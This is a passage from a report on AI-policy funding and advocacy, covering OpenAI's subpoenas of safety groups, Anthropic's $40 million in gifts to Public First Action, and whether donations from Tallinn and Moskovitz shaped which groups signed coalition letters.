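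Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff to serve papers was standard. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of evading the question of "who is really funding them", The Decoder reported. Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe Encode consisted of people who "actually care about this". Johnston said his group, the Midas Project, had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He also said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena.

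OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence that Musk funded Encode. Its broader suspicion about competitors had some basis, because Tallinn supported Encode in 2025 and had invested in Anthropic, but his fund disclosed that grant without a court order. OpenAI also demanded the Midas Project's correspondence with lawmakers, which it did not need to identify the group's donors. That demand supports the groups' complaint that OpenAI wanted to intimidate them, but does not prove it.

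### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic made its first $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "vast resources" had gone to organizations on the other side. Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on 21 July.

By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, a quarter of it from Anthropic's first gift. Most of the other donors are unknown. Transformer calculated that the group had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors. Six people gave directly to the super PACs, so their names had to be disclosed. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000.

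Anthropic barred the group from using either donation to influence elections, but the restriction may have less effect than it seems. Suppose an advocacy group has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend $6 million of it on public education and $4 million on elections. If a company then gives it $6 million that can't be spent on elections, the group can use that money for education and spend the full $10 million on elections. A week after Anthropic's first donation, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores. He later signed the September letter as an individual.

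Brad Carson helps lead both Public First Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The latter takes no money from for-profit corporations, but Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million, so it is fair to ask whether Carson would criticize the company. Eight weeks after Anthropic's second gift, Americans for Responsible Innovation published the September letter, whose signers wrote, without making an exception for Anthropic, that the laboratories could not be trusted to set safety rules.

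This is only modest evidence of Carson's independence. The letter criticized Anthropic along with its rivals, but it asked for much that Anthropic already supported. In its July announcement, the company had called for independent evaluations and for governments to be able to block dangerous models. Carson's independence would be better tested if his allies proposed a law that Anthropic opposed.

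### Did the money change who worked together?

Much of the alliance did not depend on Tallinn or Moskovitz. Unions can pay for lobbying with their members' dues. Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action and Mothers Against Media Addiction do not appear among the fund's grants for 2025 or 2026. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis already had an audience and political contacts when they campaigned against the moratorium.

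The donors' money may have helped safety groups reach more conservatives afterward. Both donors had supported the Center for AI Safety, from which Humans First grew. Moskovitz had given money to the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the New Orleans meeting. This funding probably helped create opportunities to cooperate, but the people who took them had their own reasons to worry about AI.

Groups with the same donors have also disagreed in public. Soares thought "Pacing the Frontier", which Encode had helped organize, was too mild. Encode and the Secure AI Project promoted SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety considered weaker than its predecessor. Tallinn had funded all of these organizations.

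The best evidence that funding mattered comes from comparing the September letter with the one that Demand Progress organized in June 2026 against the Great American AI Act. None of the seven September signers with known grants from Tallinn or Moskovitz had signed in June, while eight of the other 13 had. The groups with these donors therefore acted alike on both letters.

The groups could have made the same choice without direction from the donors. Tallinn's evaluators tend to favor groups that worry about catastrophe, and those groups had the most to gain from the federal safety rules in the June draft. This explanation fits the Institute for Family Studies less well, because its main concern is family life. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has no known grant from either donor, also stayed out in June, while the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group with no known grant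 from either, signed.

Funding probably made more difference to the state bills, which required months of paid work. Encode and the Secure AI Project were both small and would have found it hard to negotiate SB 53 throughout 2025 without outside money.
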